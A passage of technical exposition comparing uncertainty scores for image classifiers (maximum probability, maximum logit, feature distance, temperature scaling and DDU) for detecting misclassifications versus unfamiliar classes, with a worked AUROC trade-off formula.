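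A classifier in use encounters unfamiliar classes and also makes mistakes on familiar ones, and a score that detects one problem can miss the other. Suppose one photograph has logits of (10, 9.5, 0) and another has (4, −1, −1). The first clearly contains something familiar, but two classes have similar logits, so the confidence is only 62%. The second gets 98.7% confidence even though its largest logit is only 4, and it may show something new. Ranking by the largest probability rejects the first photograph before the second, which is right for catching errors, while ranking by the largest logit rejects the second one first.

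Disagreement and feature distance can both miss an ambiguous photograph, because it can have typical features and make every network equally unsure. Feature distance may also flag an image that the network classifies correctly, such as a cat in fog, because its features are unusual. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which shifted images of known classes counted as familiar, and these were very hard for every method.

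This fits the earlier results on catching errors, where the largest probability beat the largest logit and a feature-distance score, and where Jaeger and colleagues found it weakest on entirely new classes. Temperature scaling gives a cleaner example, because it never changes the predicted class. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet results, it raised the AUROC for far images from 77.9% to 80.3%. But when the classifier refused its most uncertain inputs, temperature scaling lowered accuracy on the rest from 92.7% to 91.4%, averaged over all refusal rates. The two measures did not conflict on CIFAR-10.

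The largest averaged probability was not always the best score for detecting errors either. On ImageNet, entropy gave a lower AURC for five of the eight sampling methods, including dropout (7.95% against 8.50%) and the ensemble (6.55% against 6.76%). This implies that the averaged probabilities were not correct for every image.

DDU avoids the conflict by using two scores, feature density for unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy for errors. With a single score, the best choice depends on how common new classes are. Let u be the share of unknown-class inputs among all those the classifier should reject, with the rest being errors on known classes. The AUROC for separating everything it should reject from its correct predictions is then

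(1 − u) × AUROC for errors + u × AUROC for unknown classes

Suppose the largest probability has an AUROC of 86% for detecting errors and 84% for detecting unknown classes, while the largest logit has 80% and 88%. The logit is better only if u is above 60%. For a classifier that gets 5% of its familiar inputs wrong, u is above 60% when there are more than 7.5 unknown inputs for every 100 familiar ones.
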